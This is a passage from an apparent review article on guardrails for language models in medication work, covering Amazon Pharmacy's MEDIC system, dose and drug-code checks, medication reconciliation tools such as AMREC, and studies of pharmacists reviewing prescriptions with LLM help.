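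The last three guardrails stop MEDIC from guessing the missing parts of a direction. A missing verb is often harmless, and MEDIC can usually fill it in from the catalogue. A missing frequency is more serious because it can't be inferred from the rest of the text. Guessing "once daily" would be reasonable for many tablets but dangerous for methotrexate, which is often taken weekly.

Only the first guardrail compares the direction with another source, the catalogue, which has values for only some parts of each drug's directions. The other four check that the direction is complete and has one value for each part.

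### How MEDIC performed

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two text-generating models on 1,200 prescriptions. One was T5, which they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of prescribers' directions and pharmacist-approved versions. The other was Claude 2.1, a general-purpose LLM from Anthropic, which they gave up to ten worked examples. Expert reviewers counted the suggestions that would have led to a near miss if a technician had used them.

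| Errors relative to MEDIC (95% confidence interval) | T5 | Claude 2.1 with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| All near misses | 1.51 times (1.03–2.31) | 4.38 times (3.13–6.64) |
| Clinically severe near misses | No significant difference | 5.87 times (2.1–19.0) |

In one case Claude added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been lethal. T5 and MEDIC both made very few severe errors, and they did not differ significantly on errors in dose or frequency. T5 did slightly better than MEDIC on standard scores of similarity to the approved text, but those scores are a poor guide to safety because they hardly change if "every 4 hours" becomes "every 12 hours".

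The researchers also tried ten invented but realistic directions on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the leading models from OpenAI and Google in late 2023. The models often made up missing details. In one example, all of them assumed that the medicine was for injection into a muscle. Adding the catalogue's information about the drug to the request improved the answers, but the models still got the hardest cases wrong. MEDIC's first guardrail instead uses this information to block any answer that conflicts with it.

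Amazon Pharmacy then used MEDIC in its live system in place of an older mixture of rules and machine learning. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). Technicians also accepted more of the suggestions and made fewer edits to those they accepted. A US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, gives the reduction as 3%, which appears to be a misprint.

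The live test compared the periods before and after the switch, so a change in staff or in the mix of prescriptions could explain part of the fall. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, and the paper omits the absolute error rates because of the company's confidentiality rules. A fall from 30 near misses per 1,000 directions to 20 would be a 33% reduction, and so would a fall from 3 to 2, but the first would prevent ten times as many errors. Near misses include only the errors that pharmacists catch, so if MEDIC's tidy suggestions made pharmacists less attentive, more errors could reach patients while the number of near misses fell.

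MEDIC also compares what the technician types with the prescriber's text and flags any difference in meaning. In a test on 795 past near misses, it flagged 95.1% of the errors. All 795 directions contained an error, so the test could not show how often MEDIC would flag a correct one. Pais and colleagues say this check performed differently in live use, where constant edits made its accuracy hard to measure.

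### What abstention bought

MEDIC made suggestions for about 80% of the 1,200 prescriptions and abstained on the rest. On the prescriptions MEDIC answered, T5 made 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.92). MEDIC did better overall only because T5 also answered the rest, often incorrectly.

The two ratios show how T5's near misses were distributed. For every 100 near misses MEDIC made, T5 made 151. Of T5's 151, 58 were on prescriptions that MEDIC answered, which leaves 93 on prescriptions where MEDIC abstained.

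| | MEDIC answered (about 80% of cases) | MEDIC abstained (about 20%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC's near misses | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| T5's near misses | 58 | 93 | 151 |

T5 therefore made 58 errors on the 80% of cases that MEDIC handled and 93 on the 20% where it abstained, an error rate about six times higher. This suggests the guardrails were good at picking out the difficult cases. The multiple is rough because Pais and colleagues rounded the 80% to the nearest 20% for confidentiality. If the true share was between 70% and 90%, the multiple is between about 4 and 14, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the two ratios.

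The table's zero for MEDIC is also too low, because it leaves out mistakes made by the people who still have to type the directions that MEDIC sends back. If technicians made 51 near misses on those cases, MEDIC's advantage would disappear. Technicians might do better than T5 on difficult directions, but the paper gives no figures. On the other hand, a technician using T5 would catch some of its errors before they reached the pharmacist.

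The same figures suggest combining the two systems. If MEDIC's guardrails had determined which cases to return and T5 had written the rest, there would have been 58 near misses instead of 100. But T5 can write anything. In one of the invented examples, it produced a direction unrelated to the original, and a pharmacy would need a further check to catch such errors.

Abstention also leaves work for people. A system that abstained on every case would make no errors but save no work, so an error rate means little without the coverage, the share of cases the system answers. Pais and colleagues report both, but only as a ratio and a rounded percentage.

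### Formats, drug codes and dose limits

Other systems limit their outputs with similar methods. The simplest is a fixed format, in which the developer lists the fields an answer must contain and the kind of value each can hold. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) includes such a format with 13 fields, among them the drug's name, strength, form and daily quantity. The daily quantity must be a number or blank, so software can reject an answer such as "one or two". The field for the directions accepts any text, so the format doesn't limit errors there.

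In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) distinguish structural guardrails, which check the form of an answer, from semantic guardrails, which check its content. A fixed format is a structural guardrail that guarantees other software can read the answer and check it further.

Standard drug codes allow some of those checks. The US National Library of Medicine's RxNorm gives a separate code to each combination of ingredient, strength and form, and the NHS dictionary of medicines and devices (dm+d) has a similar role in the UK. A drug's name alone can be ambiguous. "Metoprolol" could mean an immediate-release tablet, usually taken twice a day, or an extended-release one, usually taken once a day. *GRASP* (2026), which develops written procedures for AI agents, lists two common failures in one medication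 check: matching a drug by free text instead of its exact code, and counting cancelled or completed orders as current. A correct code would not prevent the second.

MEDIC's catalogue combines RxNorm with the US Food and Drug Administration's drug directory and Amazon Pharmacy's own records. RxNorm's weekly and monthly updates can lag behind drug approvals, so the researchers add new products from the directory every day. The combined catalogue covers about 99% of the pharmacy's medicines. Such a look-up also helps with drugs that an LLM handles badly. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that language models do well on common drug interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training. However, a look-up would have prevented few of the failures that Normand and colleagues found in the NHS medication reviews.

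Dose-range checks compare the dose with a minimum and maximum for the drug. None of MEDIC's five guardrails is a check of this kind. The limits must apply to the right period, as the methotrexate example shows. A patient who takes 20 mg once a week and one who takes 20 mg every day take the same single dose, so a limit on the single dose would pass both directions. A limit on the weekly dose would separate them, because the weekly totals are 20 mg and 140 mg. Other drugs, such as the paracetamol in the test by Kousar and colleagues, need a limit on the single dose as well. No range check can detect a dose that is within the limits but differs from what the prescriber ordered, because detecting it requires a comparison with the original text.

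### Confidence scores

A developer could also use the model's confidence to decide when the model should abstain. The software calculates a score from the probabilities of the words in the answer and passes the case to a person if the score is below a threshold. The advantages are that this method needs no catalogue and applies to any kind of output.

Pais and colleagues found that T5's confidence scores were misleadingly high, which made them unsuitable for picking out difficult cases. One likely reason is that the probability a model gives a word depends heavily on how common the wording is. Since most tablets have daily directions, a model can be very confident of "once daily" for a drug that patients should take weekly.

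Hakim and colleagues trained a model to translate Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English. They measured its uncertainty at each word by the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is higher when the model is less certain. If two candidate words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If both have a probability of 0.5, it is 1 bit. When they averaged the entropy over each translation, the translations that experts judged clinically accurate had higher average entropy than the inaccurate ones. Reviewing only translations above an entropy threshold would therefore have selected the better translations and missed the worse ones.

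Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overconfident in the cases it was most likely to get wrong. Averaging may also hide the problem, since one doubtful drug name has little effect on the average for a long report. A confidence score could still work for another model or task, but the developer would have to show on real cases that the errors fall below the threshold.

Even a model with reliable sources needs a stopping rule. *Confident but unsupported*, a paper on assessing drug-induced liver injury, points out that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate what they show.

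### Blocking "never events"

In healthcare, a never event is a serious error that proper safeguards should make impossible. Hakim and colleagues applied the idea to side-effect reports translated from Japanese into English. Their example of a never event is a wrong drug name, since an invented name could direct a safety investigation at the wrong medicine. Their guardrail compares the drug names in both versions, using a dictionary to match brand names with generic ones, and stops the translation if a name appears in only one.

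The translations needed such a check, as reviewers found errors in drug names in 59% of the 210 they assessed. In a random sample of 20 reports, the guardrail caught every drug name that the model had invented. Twenty reports are too few to establish that it would always do so, but by design its exact search will find any invented name that is in the dictionary and correctly spelled. The guardrail missed misspelled names when the same report also contained the correct spelling.

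The method worked less well for side effects. Even in human translations, many terms had no match, possibly because side effects are often named with ordinary words. A guardrail that stops many correct translations would leave people with most of the work. Drug names suit this kind of check better because they are distinctive and dictionaries list nearly all of them.

Hakim and colleagues argue for blocking such errors before anyone reads them, because a reviewer who corrects an invented detail may later remember it as true. GSK, the drug company whose reports they used, paid for the study and employed most of the researchers.

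A pharmacy could apply the same rule to prescription directions and block any drug, number or frequency that is in the output but not in the prescriber's text or the catalogue. It would also need to check for details in the original that are missing from the output. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested LLMs on extracting medication lists from structured records and found that omissions were a bigger problem than inventions for every model and data format. It also cites an evaluation of LLM-written clinical notes in which 1.47% of sentences contained an invention and 3.45% an omission.

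### What happens without the limits

In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested how well a general-purpose LLM handles medication facts without a catalogue or guardrails. In the summer of 2025, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three tasks, each with strict instructions about the answer's format.

For the first, GPT-4o had to list every available form and strength of 290 drugs. It got the complete list right for 138 of them (47.6%, although the abstract says 49%). It left out 358 real products and listed 330 that did not exist. The researchers give an overall accuracy of 65.6%, but they seem to have subtracted the omissions from the model's correct answers. By their counts, the model listed about 1,730 of the 2,088 real products, or 83%. It averaged 0.8 errors per drug for drugs with fewer than five products and 6.1 for those with more than ten.

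For the second task, GPT-4o was given five example orders and then wrote an order for each of 38 other drugs from the name alone. Two pharmacists found drug errors in six of the orders and poor or non-standard abbreviations in eight. Only 25 (65.8%) had neither problem. Most of the six orders with drug errors look normal.

| Order | The pharmacists' objection |
|---|---|
| Bupropion 150 mg by mouth twice daily | The immediate-release tablet does not come in 150 mg. The order would suit the sustained-release version |
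| Diltiazem 60 mg by mouth twice daily | The immediate-release version needs four doses a day. The order would suit the 12-hour version |
| Hydralazine 25 mg by mouth twice daily | Patients need at least three or four doses a day |
| Diphenoxylate/atropine 5 mg/0.05 mg, one tablet four times daily as needed | Each tablet contains half that dose, and the order omits the reason (diarrhoea) |

A fixed format would accept all four. To reject them, the software would need facts about each drug, such as its available strengths and how often patients take each version. The task was also harder than transcription, because the model had no prescriber's direction to copy and no patient to consider. GPT-4o might well have transcribed "bupropion SR 150 mg twice daily" without difficulty. The results are evidence against using an LLM's memory as a drug catalogue.

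The third task was to find the interacting pair in a list of three to six medicines, or to answer "No interaction". This restricted format made answers easy to mark, but GPT-4o was right only 54.7% of the time from memory and 69.2% when it could search the web. On lists with no interaction, searching reduced the median share of correct answers from 100% to 40%. In a pharmacy, these false alarms would add to the alerts that clinicians already override.

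### Newer systems

Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4o in general, but they still invent details when reading prescriptions. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Indian outpatient prescriptions. None came close to zero fabrications in the fields about medicines. Most of those errors were wrong generic names, which the models had to infer because the prescriptions never print them. Gemini fabricated fewer medicine entries than GPT-5.6 but more entries overall, because it filled in more fields and so had more chances to be wrong.

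The generic-name errors also suggest dividing the work differently. The model could copy the brand name from the page, and the software could then look up the ingredient in a catalogue, leaving the field blank if it could not find the brand.

Small extraction models remain competitive with LLMs on narrow tasks. *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with an older extraction system on French dosing instructions. Only LLMs with extra training on the task matched the older system's accuracy. The two made different kinds of mistakes. The older system structured the text more precisely, while the LLMs handled nuances of meaning better. The final strategy reached 91% accuracy, which would leave nearly one instruction in ten wrong, so a pharmacy would still need guardrails or a person to check the results.

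Other researchers have let LLMs write the patient's instructions freely. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals provided test prescriptions, and ChatGPT-4.0's instructions had a median quality score of 88.4. A small Llama model scored 66.5 on its own and 79.9 with access to patient leaflets, but the difference between its two scores was not statistically significant. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Supported Instructions for Medication Use* tested 104 outpatient scenarios, and with the best prompt, 94.3% of the texts were fully or partially acceptable. The invented details appeared in prescriptions for medicines that patients take only when they have symptoms. Such prescriptions often omit more details, such as how long to wait between doses, and a model that writes freely can make up plausible ones.

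Free text may well be clearer and more helpful to patients than MEDIC's fixed word order. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that strict controls can make the wording less fluent, and they did not collect patients' opinions of MEDIC's directions. But software cannot easily check a paragraph of advice against a catalogue. One compromise would be to generate the dose, route and frequency under strict limits and let an LLM write only the explanation around them.

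### How the limits fail

Limits on output depend on the data behind them. MEDIC uses the same catalogue to fill in missing parts of a direction and to check the parts that the model extracts. If the catalogue wrongly lists "by mouth" as the route for a tablet that dissolves under the tongue, and a prescriber leaves out the route, MEDIC will add "by mouth" and the first guardrail will find no conflict. The same mistake would appear on every direction for that drug that omits the route. If the prescriber writes "under the tongue", the guardrail will block a correct direction. That error is safer, and it is easier to notice because technicians will see that MEDIC makes no suggestion.

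MEDIC's flagging function was worse at detecting errors in verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalogue lacked the relevant data. During the live test, suggestions went into a review queue if technicians rejected or heavily edited them, or if they led to a near miss. Specialists then traced the cause and updated the catalogue or the training data. This process can correct only errors that somebody notices, so it will miss a wrong catalogue entry that both the technician and the pharmacist accept.

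A direction can also pass every check and be wrong. "Take one tablet by mouth once daily" has a verb, a dose, a route and a frequency, each with a single permitted value. If the drug is methotrexate, only a catalogue entry for its frequency or a limit on the weekly dose would catch the error. The most dangerous drugs are a sensible place to start adding such rules, but developers can only write them for errors they anticipate.

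A system's scope can also widen gradually until its original limits no longer suit it. Pais and colleagues suggest extending MEDIC to faxes, scanned documents and spoken prescriptions, and using newer LLMs to clean up the text and assemble the directions. Each change could be useful but would introduce errors that the original tests did not cover. For example, a scanner might misread "1.0 mg" as "10 mg" before MEDIC receives the text, and MEDIC would then copy the wrong dose. If an LLM assembled the final direction, the system could invent words, which the original design prevents.

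Pharmacies have a reason to widen the system's scope, because each additional direction it handles saves a technician some typing. MEDIC's guardrails are separate layers that engineers can easily change or remove, which helps with maintenance but also makes it easy to relax a guardrail that blocks too many suggestions. If Amazon dropped the second guardrail to cover directions with several doses, it could not rely on the published results, because the researchers excluded those directions from their data. It would need new tests on the directions that carry the most risk.

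Pais and colleagues also propose adding a chatbot to answer questions about a prescription or about medicines in general. A patient might ask whether she can drink alcohol with her tablets. The answer would have no verb, dose or frequency to extract, so the five guardrails would have nothing to check.

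## Reconciling medication lists step by step

Unlike MEDIC, which works from a single direction written by one prescriber, medication reconciliation starts from several lists that different people wrote at different times. These lists often disagree. An AI tool can copy every line correctly and still produce a wrong list, because some lines are out of date.

A hospital's own medication record is a poor starting point for reconciliation. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee took best possible medication histories for 372 older inpatients and found that 80% of the electronic records at admission lacked a prescribed drug, 41% listed a drug that could not be verified in recent pharmacy records, and 36% had a different dose (*ensuring best possible medication history*, 2022).

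### A model, a rule or a person for each step

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables, using the simplest tool that could handle each section. Fixed rules extracted simple items, such as where the patient went after discharge, and an LLM extracted the medication lists. For sections of intermediate difficulty, rules ran first and the LLM took over only if the result failed a check. Reconciliation could be divided up on the same principle.

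| Subtask | Who or what does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the sources | A program requests records, and a person interviews the patient | A program can make the same requests every time, but records do not show what the patient actually takes |
| Extract the entries | A rule for coded records, a model for free text | A rule reads a coded field exactly, but free text has too many possible wordings |
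| Match entries to drug codes | A rule, with unmatched names going to a person | A dictionary holds the answer |
| Merge duplicates | A rule for identical entries, a person for the rest | Two similar entries may be one medicine or two |
| List the discrepancies | A rule | Comparing coded entries is exact and repeatable |
| Decide which were intended | A person, with a model finding relevant passages | The reason is often missing from the records |
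| Update the list | A person approves, and a program writes the change | Later prescribers will rely on it |

Some hospitals already collect records routinely. Staff at Carle Health, a US health system, consult outside medication histories for 99% of high-risk patients, according to vendor data in Healthcare IT News' *AI-powered med history system improves care, reduces work at Carle Health*. But pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, and she may no longer be taking them. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) is developing a tool that gathers records, flags discrepancies and gaps in adherence, and prepares a summary for whoever interviews the patient. DIHI describes only anticipated benefits.

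Whether to use a rule or a model for extraction depends on the source. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, LLMs listed the current medicines of 200 synthetic patients from coded records. The correct list was, by definition, every medicine with the status "active", so a one-line filter would have got all 200 lists right. The best LLM got 197 exactly right, and the much smaller Mistral-7B got between 87 and 153, depending on how the researcher formatted the records.

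An LLM is more useful for free text. Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors check a sample of the items an LLM had extracted against the original summaries. The doctors judged 99.3% of items correct for medicines on admission and 97.2% for medicines at discharge. Processing all the summaries cost about €1,900, or less than one cent each. However, the medication sections of these summaries are usually lists already, and a dose change in the middle of a clinic note is harder to extract.

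Matching medication names to codes is mostly a matter of looking them up in a good dictionary. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on outpatient notes at Vanderbilt. Comparing the names as written gave the right standard label 81% of the time. Tidying the spelling and punctuation raised this to 87%, and adding a curated dictionary of alternative names raised it to 94%. Synonyms from a public drug vocabulary achieved only 74%, so a hospital probably needs to add the names its own staff use. An LLM drafted most of the reference labels, so these figures measure agreement with a partly machine-made answer key.

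A rule can safely merge two entries if they have the same code, dose and frequency. Near-duplicates need a person to review them, as the NHS patient on two strengths of ramipril showed. The merged entry should keep both sources in case one turns out to be wrong.

A program can easily compare the lists, but someone has to define what counts as a match. Jiang and colleagues checked whether 27,552 mentions of medicines in the notes also appeared in the patients' structured medication histories.

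| What counts as a match | Share of mentions with a match |
|---|---|
| Same medicine, same visit | 16.7% |
| Same medicine, ingredient or broad drug category, same visit | 54.9% |
| As above, or within 30 days of the note | 90.2% |

The strict definition lists many differences that are due only to wording or timing, but the loose one can hide dangerous discrepancies. Almost all the extra matches at the same visit came from broad categories, which can pair different drugs. If a doctor switches a patient from warfarin to apixaban, another blood thinner, and both fall into one category, the program would report a match even though the patient might be taking both. It would be safer to show such pairs side by side and still count them as discrepancies.

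A person should still decide whether a change was intended. In an audit of the Vanderbilt data, labels for the drug agreed in 92% of the valid mentions, but labels for what had happened to it, such as a start or a stop, agreed in only 53%. Often a model also has no explanation to read, as with the 43 justified but unexplained discrepancies in the study of 65 admissions.

### What researchers have tested

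Most research on AI for reconciliation covers only the tasks in the first few rows of the assignment table. All 94 studies in the review by Tabja Bortesi and colleagues dealt with building the medication history. Two also dealt with identifying discrepancies, and none went further.

In one of the two studies that identified discrepancies, a model extracted medicines from clinical notes, and software compared them with the discharge prescriptions and labelled each "matched" or "discrepant". In the other, a web application retrieved the patient's list, the patient confirmed it or added missing medicines, and the application flagged the differences. Only the second study included information from the patient, and it was also the review's only usability study.

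The review excluded tools that use only fixed rules, so it understates what software can do. It cites an earlier review in which about half of the electronic reconciliation tools detected discrepancies automatically. To resolve discrepancies, a model would need training examples labelled with what the clinician intended, which records rarely contain. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues suggest collecting this information first for the most dangerous medicines, such as drugs that prevent blood clots.

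Their search ended on 10 June 2024, before most current LLMs existed. The later studies by Schwethelm, Jiang and their colleagues used real patients' records, but retrospectively. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* evaluates an LLM agent called MIRA on reconciliation, among other tasks. Another LLM graded the results, and a doctor checked some of the grades without knowing whether each answer came from MIRA or a human. He agreed with the grading LLM on 96.5% of 200 diagnoses, which is only indirect evidence that it can grade medication lists.

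Evidence from patients during their care is thinner. Besides the brief NUHS figures from Singapore, there is *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, a prospective study from general practice. It reports that AI collected more of patients' medical histories than GPs did, including more allergies. The GPs found many of the additions unnecessary, such as an undated ankle sprain, and said they would not recommend the tool because sorting through them took too long. The study covered medical histories in general, but a medication tool that listed every cream and old antibiotic would create the same kind of work.

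### AMREC and the arithmetic of long lists

AMREC (Atman Medication Reconciliation Conversational AI agent) goes further than most of these systems because it also questions the patient. *A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* describes its two parts. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training extracts 18 elements from each prescription on the patient's existing list. A voice agent then goes through the list with the patient, corrects anything that differs from what the patient takes, and finishes by asking about any other medicines and clarifying the details.

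In user testing, the agent could confirm, correct, remove and add medicines. This shows that the conversation can work, but not that the agent can produce an accurate list for a confused patient on a noisy ward. The developers say AMREC needs more work before deployment.

The extraction model was right for 98.3% of elements, and a prescription has 18 elements. If errors were independent, the chance that all 18 were right would be 0.983¹⁸, or about 73%. For a list of ten medicines, the chance that every element was right would be 0.983¹⁸⁰, or about 5%. The median number of medicines was higher still, at 12 or 13, in the two groups of patients in *Evaluating time-based outcomes of a pharmacist–doctor collaborative discharge medication reconciliation model*.

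Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. If the model misreads a badly formatted prescription, it may get the drug, strength and form wrong together. This clustering doesn't change the average number of errors, about three per ten-drug list, but it concentrates them in fewer prescriptions.

| How the errors fall | Prescriptions fully right | Ten-drug lists fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 73% | 5% |
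| Three at a time | 90% | 34% |
| All 18 elements at once | 98% | 84% |

The last two rows still assume that errors are independent from one prescription to the next. If a whole list is hard to read, the errors would be concentrated in even fewer lists.

In *Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models*, Abdul-Quddoos, Dong and Qian (2025) tested small language models on labelling medication changes in clinical notes. Each change needed five labels: what happened, when, how certain it was, who initiated it, and whether the note negated it. The best model found 72% of the correct labels but got all five right for only 29% of the changes. If the errors had been independent, the second figure would have been at most 19%. The errors therefore clustered, but most changes still had at least one wrong label.

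A list with one wrong element may still be safe, depending on which element is wrong. If the prescriber's name is wrong, the patient's treatment probably won't change. A wrong dose can be copied directly into the hospital order and then given to the patient. A wrong dose is also harder to notice than a misspelled drug name, which will fail to match a code, because 5 mg and 10 mg may both be normal doses of the same drug. The frequency matters too, because it determines the total daily dose.

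Average accuracy over all 18 elements can hide lower accuracy on the dose. Suppose the dose is right only 95% of the time and the other 17 elements average 98.5%. The overall figure is 98.3%, but about 40% of ten-drug lists would contain at least one wrong dose. Developers should therefore report accuracy for each element, for whole prescriptions and for whole lists.

AMREC's conversation could correct some of these errors, but patients vary in how well they know their medicines. A patient who knows only that she takes "the small white one" in the morning cannot confirm that it is 2.5 mg, and she might agree with whatever the agent reads out.

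### A stopped anticoagulant

A clinician can check a medication list much faster if each entry links to the sentence it came from and gives that sentence's date. Suppose a 76-year-old man goes into hospital in October 2026. In June, a clinic stopped his apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, because of bleeding, but the hospital's list still includes it. A checkable output would show all the evidence about the apixaban together.

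| Source | Date | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital medication list | 12 March 2025 | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | Current |
| Pharmacy records | 8 May 2026 | 28 days' supply, and none since | Supply has run out |
| Stomach clinic letter | 3 June 2026 | "Apixaban stopped today because of bleeding" | Stopped |
| Surgical clinic letter | 20 August 2026 | "Current medicines: apixaban 5 mg twice daily, bisoprolol 2.5 mg once daily" | Current |
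| GP record | None | The request failed | Not searched |

Even if an extraction model read every line of this table correctly, the hospital might still restart apixaban. Simple rules for resolving the conflict would fail too. A majority vote would restart the drug because two sources list it as current and only one lists it as stopped. Choosing the most recent source would also restart it, because the surgical clinic wrote its August letter after the decision to stop but copied the old list into it.

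The pharmacist opens the June letter and asks the man what he takes. He says he has not taken apixaban since the bleed. She still has to ask the clinic whether it meant to stop the drug permanently or for a few weeks, because restarting it could cause another bleed and leaving it out by mistake could allow a clot.

When the clinic confirms that the stop was permanent, she records apixaban as stopped, with the date, the reason and a link to the letter. If she only deleted the entry, the next import from the surgical clinic could put it back. In *AI can make health system pharmacy faster, safer, smarter* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), Alan Portnoy, a clinical pharmacist at a drug database company, describes a similar error in a relative's care. Her doctor had stopped some medicines, but the hospital's record system was not connected to the one that showed the change, so the hospital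 restarted them. Portnoy got the mistake corrected, but a rehabilitation facility then restarted the medicines again.

The last row of the table matters because a blank could have several meanings. "Not found" means the software searched a source and the medicine wasn't there. "Not taking" is a claim about the patient, and it needs evidence such as his own account. "Not searched" means nobody knows what the source contains. If the output showed all three as a blank, a failed connection to the GP's system would look the same as a GP record with no apixaban.

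Some products infer that a patient has stopped a medicine. The record system described in Elation Health's *Reconciling active medications* flags medicines as "likely not taking" based on the length of the prescription, when the patient collected it, and the patient's age and listed medical problems. It explains each flag so that a clinician can check it. But a patient who gets free samples, or pays cash at a pharmacy outside the network, could look the same in the record as one who has stopped. The clinician can also discontinue several medicines at once, which saves time but makes it easier to approve a wrong flag along with the right ones.

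### Finding what is missing

Source links make wrong entries easy to check but do little to reveal omissions. A pharmacist can check ten entries by opening ten links, but she has to read every source to find an eleventh medicine that the model left out, which is the work the tool was supposed to save her.

An omission can also make a wrong entry look right. If the model misses the sentence in the June letter, the output shows apixaban as current, with no conflict and working links to two sources that list the drug.

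Even experts reading carefully disagree about what is missing. *Beyond GPT-4* discusses a study in which three pharmacists reviewed GPT-4's rewrites of NHS guides to injectable medicines. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 of the 153 subsections, but all three found one in only eight. The disagreement was not limited to omissions, since all three never agreed on an addition or a change of meaning. This suggests that a single reviewer is a weak safeguard.

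LLMs often leave things out when they write summaries. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* cites a test of GPT-4 on 100 emergency department visits, in which 47% of the summaries omitted something clinically relevant and 42% included made-up information. Some omissions were likely because the task required shortening the notes. According to *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, the doctors' notes averaged about 800 words and GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235. A medication list has to be complete, so a tool should extract every entry and leave any shortening to a later step.

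Small models also omit more as the list grows. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Mistral-7B found 96% of the medicines for patients who took one medicine and 24% for patients who took eleven. Llama-3.3-70B stayed close to perfect up to 16 medicines. The length of the medical history made no difference, which suggests that the small models had trouble writing out long lists rather than reading long records. Asking for the medicines in one document at a time might therefore help. The patients were synthetic and their records tidy, so omission rates on real records could be higher.

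Software can find some omissions by searching every document for drug names and showing the pharmacist each mention that isn't linked to an entry. This would catch the June sentence about apixaban that the model had missed. Schwethelm and colleagues use a similar check for the patient's condition at discharge, sending any text left over after the rules have run to an LLM. A search for drug names would produce false alarms, such as "allergic to penicillin" or "mother took warfarin", and would miss misspelled names. But the pharmacist would have only a few sentences to read instead of the whole record.

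Two studies in the review by Tabja Bortesi and colleagues used a statistical method to suggest medicines that might be missing from a patient's pharmacy list by comparing it with other patients' lists. A suggestion can prompt a useful question, but it cannot establish that the patient takes the drug. AMREC's final questions about other medicines are more direct. Ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, for example, may not be recorded anywhere, so someone has to ask the patient about it.

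## Making the clinician's check a real one

Most AI tools for medicines pass their output to a pharmacist or doctor for approval, and hospitals often treat that approval as the main safeguard. It works only if the clinician notices when the output is wrong. The NHS evaluation is one reason to doubt that clinicians will, since the clinician who judged the system's reviews seems to have been influenced by them. Other researchers have tested this directly by comparing clinicians with and without an AI tool, and by giving clinicians advice they knew was wrong.

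### Six pharmacists in Singapore

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, wrote notes and prescriptions for 40 fictional hospital patients and planted 91 errors, adapted from reports of errors that pharmacists had caught in practice. Six pharmacists each reviewed seven or eight cases with an LLM's output beside them and a different seven or eight without it, in random order and at least a day apart. They had an hour and a half for each set. An answer counted as correct only if it named the drug and the problem and proposed an acceptable correction that posed no significant risk to the patient.

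The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet after comparing five LLMs. They used it without a drug reference, because giving it passages from the hospital's guidelines reduced its accuracy from 51% to 49%.

| | Errors correctly identified | Errors capable of serious harm | Reported problems that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | About 44% | 52% |
| LLM alone | 51% | 52% | 35% |
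| Pharmacist with LLM | 61% | 66% | 57% |

The 44% is an inference from the researchers' statement that the tool increased detection of serious errors 1.5-fold.

Pharmacists with the tool found about a third more errors, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three arms (p = 0.38). If the arms were equally accurate, chance would produce differences at least this large 38% of the time. With only six pharmacists and widely varying scores, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Even pharmacists using the tool missed about ten of the 29 errors capable of serious harm.

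Dosing errors were the exception to the general improvement. Ong and colleagues describe a decline with the tool but give the figures as "52% vs. 43%" without labelling them. The pharmacists probably identified 52% of dosing errors alone and 43% with the tool, though this is uncertain because elsewhere the paper puts the figure with the tool first.

In an earlier version of the study, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave three junior pharmacists a GPT-4 tool and also found that accuracy on doses fell. They suggested that GPT-4 had trouble reading the dosing tables in its drug references. For the later tool, which had no such references, they suggest that Claude's general training lacked current dosing guidance. In both cases the pharmacists may have trusted the model on doses when it was wrong, but we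 cannot tell from average scores how often someone abandoned a correct answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Tests of newer models often leave out the pharmacist. For instance, *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five LLMs on 100 prescriptions from a pharmacists' skills competition but scored only the models.

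### Pre-screening outpatient prescriptions

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) did include pharmacists. The researchers ran Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on a Chinese teaching hospital's own server. For each drug code on a prescription, software fetched the drug's package insert (its official prescribing information) and added the relevant parts to the request. The model then listed any problems, with supporting evidence and a recommended action. It made false statements on 4.7% of prescriptions with the inserts and 19.7% without them.

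Two pharmacists with one to two years' experience reviewed 213 real prescriptions after the event, with no effect on patients' care. Each pharmacist reviewed one half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with the tool, two weeks apart, so that every prescription was reviewed once without the tool and once with it, by different people. Two senior pharmacists had independently assessed the same prescriptions, with a third settling disagreements, and 62 were judged inappropriate.

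| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with LLM | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught | 34 of 62 (55%) | 61 of 62 (98%) | 62 of 62 (100%) |
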